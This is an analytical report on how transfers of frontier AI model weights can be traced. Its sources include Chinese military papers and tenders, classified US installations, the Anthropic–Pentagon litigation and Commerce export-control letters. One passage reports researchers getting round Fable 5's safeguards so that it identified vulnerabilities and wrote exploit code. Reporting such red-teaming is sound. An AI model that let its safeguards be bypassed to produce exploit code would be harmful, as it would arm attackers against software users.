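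The language model downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked were also mostly of small models, with about three-quarters going to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In February 2026, six of Alibaba's small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models of Moonshot, OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Alibaba's lead in downloads is therefore weak evidence about who holds the largest Chinese models.

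But the large models are also available to anyone. The most recent estimate, from Mozilla, is that they trail the best closed models by four months. Casper and colleagues give 6 to 12 months, based on estimates from 2024 and 2025. IEEE ComSoc's *China’s open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. This compares countries, but it is relevant because the leading Chinese models are mostly open and the leading American ones mostly closed.

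Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* goes further and finds that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seem to have caught up with or even overtaken their global counterparts. This fits Lambert and Brand's finding that the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024, in blind tests where people compared answers. But if the claim is that open models have overtaken the best closed ones, it conflicts with the other estimates.

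A gap of four months is short enough for publication to count as a channel for frontier weights. Publication is also the largest known channel. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, finds that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights. If several stopped, the gap could widen quickly, and transfers of their newest models would move to channels that leave fewer records.

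### Chinese military papers that name Llama

Military researchers sometimes publish what they have done with a model, which can show that an army has it when download counts cannot. In November 2024, Reuters reported on three academic papers by Chinese researchers, some at institutes of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In the main paper, from June 2024, six researchers described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions that they had built from an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body.

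The researchers had trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny amount compared with the data used to train a new language model. They did not say whether any unit used it. Meta replied that its terms prohibited use by the PLA, but it had little means of enforcing those terms on anyone who already had the files.

The paper is good evidence of a transfer, and better than most announcements of government partnerships, because researchers cannot retrain Llama in this way without its weights. It is poor evidence that the PLA had frontier capabilities, since a Llama model of that size was already well behind the best models in 2024.

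The Reuters article covered three papers, not a random sample of Chinese military research, so it doesn't show how common such work was. Other institutes may have used Llama without publishing anything, or published without naming the model. The article also came about five months after the main paper, and the researchers must have had the weights for some time before finishing the paper.

### Tenders that name DeepSeek

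In October 2025, Reuters described a review of hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. Reuters had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. It could not determine whether all the products had been built, and cautioned that a patent may not lead to a working system.

The numbers do not show that the PLA uses DeepSeek twelve times as much as Qwen. DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, so officials may have used its name to mean any capable language model. A unit with suitable machines could also download either model without a tender, as the French armed forces ministry did with the open models on its GenIAl platform.

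Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have studied larger collections. In 2021, they published an analysis of 343 AI-related PLA contracts from 2020, and in 2025, they published one of 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA had awarded in 2023 and 2024. The second collection is about eight times as large, but it covers a longer period and the researchers assembled it differently, so the PLA's purchases did not necessarily grow eightfold. Neither collection could include contracts that the PLA kept secret.

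A tender shows only that a unit wants to buy something. The unit may cancel the purchase or receive no acceptable offers. An award identifies a supplier, but the supplier may deliver late, deliver a different model or fail to deliver. To establish that a system works, an analyst would need evidence such as acceptance test results or accounts from users.

Documents from early in a purchase can be better evidence of a transfer than later ones. A paper about a laboratory experiment can prove that its authors had the weights, even if no soldier ever uses the result. An award for "intelligent decision software" may lead to a working system without showing which model it uses.

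The wording of a tender matters more than whether it names a model. If a unit asks for a server with DeepSeek's R1 already installed, an award makes a transfer likely. A search for the word "DeepSeek" would also count tenders for software that is compatible with DeepSeek, but those buyers may already have the model, plan to get it later or only want to keep the option open.

A model's country of origin also matters. A PLA institute can obtain either Llama or DeepSeek, and both are transfers, but only the first gives American weights to a foreign military, since DeepSeek is a Chinese model. A table that combined the two would be of little use for studying the effect of American export policy. If the PLA is replacing Llama with Chinese models, the table could show rising use even as the PLA's use of American weights fell.

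### When the records close

Access to these records depends on Chinese websites staying open to foreigners. In spring 2023, CNKI, China's main academic database, suspended many foreign subscribers' access to theses, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. The same spring, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Wind, a large supplier of Chinese financial data, had also restricted some company information for overseas clients. The newspaper linked the restrictions partly to reports by American research institutes, including CSET, that used public Chinese data to study sensitive technology.

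If that account is right, this kind of research can reduce the material available for later studies. Chinese officials can use a detailed report on military tenders to learn which websites foreign analysts use and which details those analysts find most revealing.

When researchers lose access to records, a fall in the number they find can look like a fall in use. Suppose PLA units issue 100 tenders naming a model in one year and 150 in the next, but the share that foreign researchers can read drops from 60 to 20 per cent. The researchers will find 60 tenders in the first year and 30 in the second. They might conclude that interest in the model had halved, even though the number of tenders had risen by half.

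Researchers could check this by counting tenders for something ordinary, such as catering, on the same websites. If the army's need for catering has stayed about the same but visible catering tenders have fallen by two-thirds, access has probably become worse. Researchers could then multiply the 30 AI tenders by three to get 90, which is comparable with the earlier 60 and shows the true increase of one-half. The correction fails if officials hide AI tenders more carefully than catering tenders, which seems likely.

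Officials may also name DeepSeek while it is new and later ask only for "a large language model". The number of tenders that name DeepSeek would then fall even if every unit still used it. Researchers can test for this by also counting tenders that describe a language model without naming one.

It helps researchers to save each notice when it first appears, with the date and the search that found it. They will then have a copy if the website closes, and can tell a notice that officials removed from one that never existed. They should also record searches that failed because a page would not load, since a blocked website and an empty list of results can both be recorded as zero.

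## Models on classified US networks: transfers known only in outline

American officials publish a good deal about the military's use of AI, but its classified networks are closed to outsiders. Some are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet, so their users cannot send requests to a developer's ordinary servers. Any model they use there has to run from a copy of its weights inside the network. Evidence that staff use a named model on an air-gapped network is therefore also evidence that its weights were transferred, although the machines holding them may belong to a contractor or cloud company.

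The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, grades its cloud systems by impact level (IL). IL4 and IL5 cover unclassified information, some of it sensitive. IL6 covers information classified as Secret, and the Pentagon uses IL7 for more highly classified networks.

### A delivery to Los Alamos

On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which works on US nuclear weapons, announced that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. Researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories share the machine. Counting the laboratories that use it would therefore give three, but the announcement describes one installation.

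The plan had been public for seven months. On 30 January, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a partnership to install OpenAI's "o-series" models on Venado. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* promised "o1 or another o-series model" and named Microsoft as a partner. Anyone compiling a list of transfers who entered o1 in January would have recorded the wrong model, several months before any weights arrived.

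The public learned how the weights travelled only about eleven months after their delivery, when Vox published *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026). According to a passage that appears in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory in May 2025 with armed security and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of o3. Los Alamos confirmed about three months later that the model was running.

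The government gained a copy of the weights in May, but the accounts differ slightly on when Venado became a classified machine. Keating's article dates its move to a secure network to August, after a period of general scientific work, while the laboratory's August release puts the move "earlier this year". If the article is right, OpenAI delivered the weights to an unclassified government computer, and the classified installation began about three months later.

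Official releases from the same day can differ in detail. *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025), from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratory, refers to the "latest o-series reasoning models" but does not give the version. The laboratory did not say whether OpenAI had changed o3 for weapons research or how many copies were running. Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, probably enough to run many copies at once.

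### Searching the procurement records

Most installations get no such announcement, so researchers also look for them in spending records. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how language models choose targets in simulated conflicts. To decide which models to test, Drinkall looked for evidence of what the US military was buying.

He first searched two official databases: SAM.gov, where agencies post contract notices, and USAspending.gov, which records federal spending. His search terms included "LLM", "Generative AI", "AI agent", "decision support" and "course of action generation", and he kept active or awarded contracts from 2024 and 2025. He then added reports from defence news outlets and statements by the Pentagon and its suppliers.

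Drinkall included a programme if its documents explicitly mentioned language models or generative AI for tasks such as planning and targeting. He also included programmes whose described functions implied a language model, and marked these as "inferred". Permission to host a model on a classified cloud was enough for inclusion if it could lead to military use later.

The resulting table has eight entries, two of which are inferred, both contracts with the data company Palantir. Another entry is the January 2025 clearance of OpenAI's GPT-4o for IL6 through Microsoft's government cloud. Drinkall describes this as clearance for Top Secret use, which appears to be a mistake, since IL6 only goes up to Secret. Clearance allows an agency to install a model but does not show that any agency did.

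Only one entry clearly places a model on a classified network. It lists Anthropic's Claude on an IL6 cloud, provided through Amazon and Palantir from November 2024. Another entry describes Defense Llama, which Scale AI adapted from Meta's Llama 3, as deployed, but gives no network level. Scale AI could start from public weights, so Meta did not have to hand over a secret model. The remaining entries are a pilot programme for war planning and two rounds of contracts, with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July 2025.

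Keyword searches depend on how officials describe a purchase. "Decision support" is an old term for many kinds of software, so searching for it will bring up contracts with no language model. But a contract for an "analytics platform" could include Claude without matching any search terms. Drinkall calls his table a "conservative overview", because many contracts leave out technical details that are classified or commercially sensitive.

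Classified contracts are a larger gap, because agencies do not post them in public databases. Where an agency does publish the amount it spent, the description may be too general to identify the software.

Subcontracts can hide the supplier, as they can in foreign military purchases. A contract's main entry names only the prime contractor, the company the government pays, so a search for payments to Anthropic could find nothing if Palantir supplies Claude as part of its own platform. Databases record some subcontracts, but a software licence within a larger product is easy to miss.

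The Pentagon can also use other transaction agreements, which let it pay for research and prototypes outside most ordinary procurement rules. Those rules produce many of the notices and standard descriptions that a researcher searches for, so an agreement outside them may leave only a press release. The gap matters for AI because an agency would want to try a new model as a prototype first.

Drinkall's search also covered only defence and decision-making. Venado belongs to an Energy Department laboratory and serves scientific research, so his mid-2025 table omits it, although OpenAI and Los Alamos had both already announced the plan. The Venado transfer is now the best documented delivery of closed weights to the US government. A search by supplier across all departments would have been more likely to find it.

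### Eight companies in one press release

On 1 May 2026, the U.S. Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced agreements to put AI on IL6 and IL7 networks. The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the morning's release named only seven of them, and that the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later.

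The release gives no model names, prices, number of copies or installation dates, and it describes the work on classified networks in the future tense. According to the release, 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, within five months, but this is no evidence of how many models the Pentagon holds on classified networks.

The eight agreements also may not cover eight different models. Microsoft's cloud can host OpenAI's models and Amazon's can host those of other developers, so a developer and its cloud company could each have an agreement that covers the same copy. There could also be more copies than agreements, since one agreement could cover several models on two separate networks.

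In a letter of 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that Congress had not received meaningful details either. She asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, a company that had not yet publicly released a model. Reflection may have had an unreleased model ready to install, but its place on the list is not evidence that it did.

Warren's letter also dates earlier agreements with OpenAI and xAI to February 2026. SpaceX now includes xAI, so two of the eight companies already had deals with the Pentagon. Warren asked whether the terms with OpenAI had changed since February and how the terms with xAI differed from the new ones. Without the answers, someone compiling a list of transfers cannot tell whether the May announcement added anything for these two companies, and could easily count the same installation twice.

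The senator's ten questions are mostly about contract terms, surveillance, autonomous weapons and testing. She did not directly ask which versions the Pentagon has installed or how many organisations hold a copy. She requested the full contracts, which might contain some of this information, but complete answers to her other questions could reveal nothing more about the transfers.

### What the Anthropic dispute revealed

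More is known about Anthropic's installations, because the company's dispute with the Pentagon went to court. In autumn 2025, the two discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

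Anthropic sued in two federal courts on 9 March. The government had to file documents to justify its decision, and Anthropic filed sworn statements about how it supplies Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California drew on both in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated 27 August, and found the designation unlawful. The order contains the fullest public account of frontier models inside the US military.

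According to the order, defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, from an earlier stage of the same case, says this use began in November through a partnership with Palantir, which matches Drinkall's entry. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

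Some of this was public before the lawsuit. The most useful new information is about who controls the copies. Anthropic's role in the deployment ends once it provides the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. It cannot view users' prompts, or access, alter or shut down a deployed model. To change the model, Anthropic must train a new one, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test themselves before it replaces the old copy.

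On classified US networks, the customer or its contractor controls the copies, so the arrangement is a transfer of weights, whereas the French and Canadian deals left open who would control them. Anthropic may also not know how many copies exist, since even its own records could undercount them if a contractor can duplicate the files on a network Anthropic cannot see.

Most of these statements come from Anthropic, which had a strong reason to show it could not sabotage its customer. But the government had the opposite interest and could examine its own machines. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that at a hearing in March, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic was unable to alter deployed models. The government also conceded it had no evidence that Anthropic could update a model on Pentagon systems without consent, although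 it said an audit was under way. In August, the court still described Anthropic's evidence as unrebutted.

The order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also describes some differences between Claude Gov and the commercial model. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The commercial version can block some requests. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used that version in 2025 and found that it refused some prompts. "The government uses Claude" can therefore refer to either of two products with different safeguards, and the order does not give a version number for either.

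The order to stop using Anthropic's products revealed many other government users. Within about a week, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and NASA had suspended or ended at least some use. This use did not necessarily involve transfers of model weights. The Department of Homeland Security told its staff to set up firewall blocks, which would cut off a service on outside servers but would not disable a copy on the department's own machines. The department was therefore probably using the models remotely.

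The time each agency allowed for ending its use of Claude is another clue. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, while a Pentagon memorandum of 5 March gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. An agency can close an account in minutes, but finding and replacing installed copies takes longer. The difference is only weak evidence of installed copies, since the Pentagon's staff might simply have relied on Claude more heavily and needed more time to replace it.

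Internal messages also showed how suppliers can be hidden inside larger contracts. Someone at the State Department gave instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders and told its teams to pause work that used the company's models. The orders show that Anthropic was working with the agency behind Venado, but not whether Claude was on a classified network there.

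Other disclosures came through the press. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a March *Washington Post* report that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it to support its bombing campaign in Iran. The court also cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in about April. As in reports on the French contract, "deploying" need not mean installing, so the Mythos reports are weaker evidence than the sworn statements about Pentagon systems.

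The second lawsuit concerned a similar designation under a different law. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would manipulate Claude's design. That fear seems to concern models that Anthropic might supply later, so it does not contradict the evidence that the company cannot change existing copies.

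The same ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems, which suggests that some copies were still there in late September. A record of who holds the weights would need an end date for each installation, and the dispute shows how hard that date would be to find. A removal order establishes that somebody had the model, but only an inspection could confirm that every unit and contractor had deleted its files.

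### What the sources establish together

| Supplier and customer | Date | Network | Model named | Evidence of an installed copy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through Palantir, to defence and intelligence agencies | In use from November 2024 | IL6 cloud | Claude, no version | Strong | Drinkall; preliminary injunction ruling |
| Anthropic, through partners, to the Pentagon | In use from March 2025 | Level not stated | Claude Gov, no version | Strong | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
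| OpenAI to Los Alamos | Delivered May 2025 | Classified by August 2025 | o3 | Strong | Los Alamos National Laboratory; van der Weij |
| OpenAI, through Microsoft, to the Pentagon | Cleared January 2025 | IL6 | GPT-4o | Clearance only | Drinkall |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to the Pentagon's AI office | Contracts in June and July 2025 | Not stated | None | Contracts only | Drinkall |
| xAI to the Pentagon | Agreement in February 2026 | Classified systems | Grok, no version | Agreement only | Warren |
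| Eight companies to the Pentagon | Announced May 2026 | IL6 and IL7 | None | Agreements only | U.S. Department of War |

The strong evidence covers two developers of closed models, OpenAI and Anthropic. The two Anthropic rows may describe the same platforms at different times, with Claude Gov replacing an earlier model. Google and xAI may well have delivered weights too, but the public evidence for them consists only of contracts and agreements.

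No row gives the number of copies. Claude Gov is the only model with a public description of how it differs from the commercial product. Prime contractors may hold copies of Claude, but the sources contain no information on which ones do, or on whether the Pentagon has shared a model with an allied government. Such sharing could require an export licence, and licensing records are confidential.

This evidence is stronger for Anthropic than for most other suppliers, largely because Anthropic went to court. A supplier that accepted the Pentagon's terms would have had no reason to file a sworn account of who controls its models. Anthropic's share of classified installations may therefore look larger than it is.

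### Why the United States looks so active

Drinkall studied the United States because it offers the most extensive public evidence, but noted that Britain and China were also exploring military uses of language models. The choice is sensible for one study, but if most researchers make the same choice, they will search American records more thoroughly and find more installations there, which adds to the impression that other countries have few.

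Foreign analysts also rely on American announcements. *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese analysis of US military AI from Fudan University, starts from the Pentagon's May release, which named eight suppliers and the network levels. American researchers studying the Chinese military have to assemble a comparable list from tenders and academic papers.

The United States can look unusually active even when its own count is too low. Suppose two countries have each made eight classified installations, and an outsider has a 50 per cent chance of learning about each one in the first country and a 5 per cent chance in the second. The outsider would expect to find four in the first country and, if disclosures are independent, would have a 66 per cent chance of finding none in the second. Correcting only the American count upwards would make the comparison even less accurate.

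In comparisons, less open governments probably look less active than they are. Their counts would have the same error as the American count, only larger. The size of the difference is unknown because nobody outside these governments has a full list for either side.

China differs from the United States in how its military can obtain models, as well as in its secrecy. The US military needs the cooperation of OpenAI or Anthropic to install their closed models, so at least one company knows about the transfer and may want to tell investors and customers. When a Chinese unit downloads an open-weight model, there may be no supplier to announce it and no contract to dispute in court.

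When Chinese records do appear, they can be more specific than American ones. The Chinese military tenders that Reuters found in 2025 named DeepSeek, but the Pentagon's release on eight companies did not name a model. A low-level purchasing office may disclose a product that a ministry's press office would leave out.

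## The Commerce Department's 2026 letters to Anthropic: licence records the public cannot see

The American government also learns about transfers from export licence applications. A company needs a licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, and it must name the recipient when it applies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system for products with both civilian and military uses. In June 2026 the department applied it to two of Anthropic's frontier models through private letters to the company.

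### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Someone counting models by product name would count two, although their weights may be nearly the same.

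Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government heard about their report. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for specified exports.

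In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). The requirement included deemed exports, in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. It therefore covered releases to Anthropic's foreign employees in California.

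Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented a customer suing the government. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

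Lutnick relaxed the controls in a second letter on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, to those organisations' foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained controlled until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a third letter. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July but continued to limit Mythos 5 to selected organisations.

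Lutnick based the withdrawal on three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of the commitments are not public.

### The legal grounds

Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the first letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there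 is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries.

An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power before. It had used the second, but more narrowly than in its letter to Anthropic, which covered every foreigner in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce regularly sends is-informed letters to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China.

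Mayer Brown also questions whether the department can control a model in this way. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. If the department meant the model itself, rather than its weights or source code, this was the first time it had treated a model as controlled technology.

The most disputed step was to treat remote use as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software on a company's servers is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS lacks that power now, although Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

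Legion LegalTech, which makes legal case-management software, challenged the order in court. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that the company had lost access to Fable 5 because it employs developers in Canada, and that it argued no existing export classification covers access to models in the cloud. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the suit once access returned. The case ended too early to produce a record of the export controls similar to the one from Anthropic's litigation against the Pentagon, which included sworn statements and a long court order about who controls copies of Claude.

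The department's internal files may also contain less than those for an ordinary licence. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler said that is-informed letters do not need their formal approval. A congressional investigator might therefore find little about the decision outside the Commerce Department.

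### Reconstructing unpublished letters

The National Law Review points out that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal of rules and notices. The public knows about the letters from Anthropic's statements, from reporters who saw copies and from lawyers who wrote about them. Reuters saw the first letter three days after Anthropic received it. Semafor was the first to report the second letter, and Axios also saw a copy. DW reports that Reuters saw the third letter too.

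Four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June had no better information than the public. They relied on "publicly available accounts" and conversations with experts. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks him to confirm which laws he had used and asks whether any other developer had received, or would receive, a similar letter.

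Without an official text, accounts differ. Before the first letter leaked, Just Security attributed is-informed letters to the department's power to stop exports that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The leaked copy showed that Lutnick had relied on the risk of military-intelligence use. Mayer Brown says the letters of 12 and 26 June were one week apart, but they were two weeks apart. S&P Global reported that the department had "partially reversed" the restriction, whereas Anthropic and Spencer Fane both describe a full withdrawal. A full withdrawal is more likely, because Spencer Fane quotes the third letter and MeriTalk's summary of a Congressional Research Service report agrees. The public cannot confirm this by looking up the rule.

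Anthropic had an interest in presenting the order as a mistake, so its claim that the reported bypass was minor deserves some caution. Its account of what the letters required is more reliable because the copies that reporters saw support it.

The order came to light quickly because it removed a product that, according to Anthropic, had reached hundreds of millions of people. If the department had instead stopped Anthropic from installing one copy for a foreign ministry, no customer would have noticed an outage, and both parties might have said nothing. The public record would then have shown neither the planned transfer nor the decision to block it.

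In April 2025, BIS sent the chip company Nvidia a letter saying that it needed a licence to export its H20 chips to China. The National Law Review identifies Nvidia's notice to investors about a $5.5 billion charge as the only public record of the letter. The department reversed its position in July without publishing any document. A listed company has to disclose a loss of that size, but Anthropic was still privately owned in June 2026 and had only filed confidentially to sell shares. Public sources can therefore establish only that at least one company has received is-informed letters about AI models.

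### When access counts as an export

The department treated access as an export, so the word covers events that a register of weights has to keep separate. Under the letter, an analyst in London who sends questions to Mythos on an American server receives an export, and an engineer from India who works on the model in San Francisco does too. A data centre in London that receives the model's files also receives an export, but it is the only one of the three that obtains a copy of the weights.

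Suppose the controls had stayed in place and BIS had granted 100 licences for Mythos in a year: 60 for foreign employees, 35 for customers who used it remotely and 5 for installations abroad. If BIS published only the total, a reader might infer that 100 foreign parties held the model, when the licences covered at most five new copies. There could be fewer than five, because the company may never carry out an export it has a licence for.

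The total could also be zero even if the controls had a large effect. In June the department removed the need for a licence, first for the organisations in the annex and then for everyone, instead of granting licences to Mythos users. Licence statistics for the month could therefore omit the whole episode, unless Anthropic filed applications that neither side has disclosed.

The annex would be more informative than such a total because it names organisations. Anthropic described them only as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI agreed to a similar arrangement at about the same time, according to Spencer Fane, and released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers at the government's request. Mayer Brown quotes the developer, without naming it, as having shared its partners' participation with the government. Officials therefore have lists of early users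 that they did not collect through licensing, but the lists cover who may use a model, and most of those users probably hold no weights.

Customers lost Fable 5 when Anthropic switched off the service, so they had been using copies held by Anthropic or a cloud company. Anthropic could not have done the same to a Claude model on a classified Pentagon network. But the shutdown does not show whether any copies were on servers outside the United States, because turning off a service does not erase its files. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that the weights of models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic never leave American territory. He cites no record for this, and the government did not use its control on weights, which was the control most likely to have created such a record.

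### Classification 4E091, from January 2025 to November 2026

BIS gives controlled products a classification number, which exporters use to check whether they need a licence. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it created number 4E091 for the weights of what it called "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and did not cover published weights. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set worldwide limits on advanced chips.

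An exporter of such weights needed a licence for any country, and BIS would normally refuse a licence for countries outside a short list of allies. The National Law Review adds that the rule also covered weights trained abroad in a facility built around American chips. Because almost everyone uses these chips, a French or Emirati developer could have needed an American licence to send its own closed model to a third country.

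The rule also gave cloud companies a role. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised companies that rent out computing power to ask whether a customer meant to export the model it was training, and to apply for a licence if the export needed one. Otherwise, they risked aiding a violation. A transfer might therefore have left a trace in the files of both the cloud company and its customer.

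Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to a later update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The control on weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another eighteen months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

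BIS removed 4E091 in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) both report the removal. BIS's press release (2026) describes the new limits on remote access to chips but does not mention weights, so someone who followed only the agency's announcements would not have learned about the removal.

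If BIS had enforced it, 4E091 would have matched the definition of a transfer better than the June letters did, because it applied to the files and not to remote use. BIS would have learned from each application who was sending the weights, who would receive them, in which country and for what purpose. Refusals would also have shown which foreign buyers wanted a closed model and could not get it lawfully.

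The record would still have had large gaps. It would have omitted thefts, as well as installations on classified American networks, which are not exports. Exporters that qualified for one of the rule's licence exceptions would not have had to apply for a licence. Officials also could not easily have checked whether a company had used its licence, because exporters file customs declarations for goods but generally not for electronic transmissions. This is part of what Brockmann of SIPRI meant when he described intangible transfers as hard to see.

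### What the law keeps confidential

Even a complete set of applications would have stayed inside the government. Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act requires officials to withhold licence applications, licences, decisions and related material obtained through licensing, as well as requests for advice on how to classify a product and information that companies have to report. A journalist cannot obtain these records under the Freedom of Information Act unless the Commerce Secretary decides releasing them is in the national interest.

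Congress has better access because the chair or senior minority member of a committee responsible for export controls can ask for the information. The committee may not publish it, however, unless the full committee decides that withholding it is against the national interest. A member could therefore learn that a developer had received a licence to install a model in Japan but be unable to tell the public.

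The rule has a reasonable purpose. An application can contain a customer's name, the price and technical details, all of which a competitor would like to see. Companies might also tell officials less if their answers could become public. But the rule restricts only the government, so a developer may announce its own licence. We would then learn mostly about the licences that companies want to publicise, as with partnerships announced in press releases.

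BIS's annual reports have given the total number of licence applications and how many it approved, denied or returned without a decision. BIS has also published licence figures by country, in some cases with the classifications that accounted for most of the trade. Such figures could have shown, for example, that BIS approved two exports of closed weights to one country in a year, without naming the exporter.

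For model weights, even this might have revealed too much. A count of electronics licences identifies nobody because thousands of companies export electronics, but only a handful of American companies have closed frontier models. A reader who saw one licence for Norway could often guess the applicant from recent news. BIS might have combined countries or left out small numbers to protect the companies, but either choice would have removed the detail that a register of transfers needs.

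With 4E091 gone, there is no separate line for such exports. If the department again requires licences for a model by private letter, the applications will probably be counted with those for other software and technology, where a rise of two or three would be impossible to notice. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control under a temporary classification, 0Y521, once it knows which technical features concern it. The public would then know which models need a licence, though the applications would remain confidential.

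### A company's own copies abroad

A company can copy its model to its own data centre in another country without involving a customer, so there may be no contract for outsiders to find. They have to infer the copy from information meant for users.

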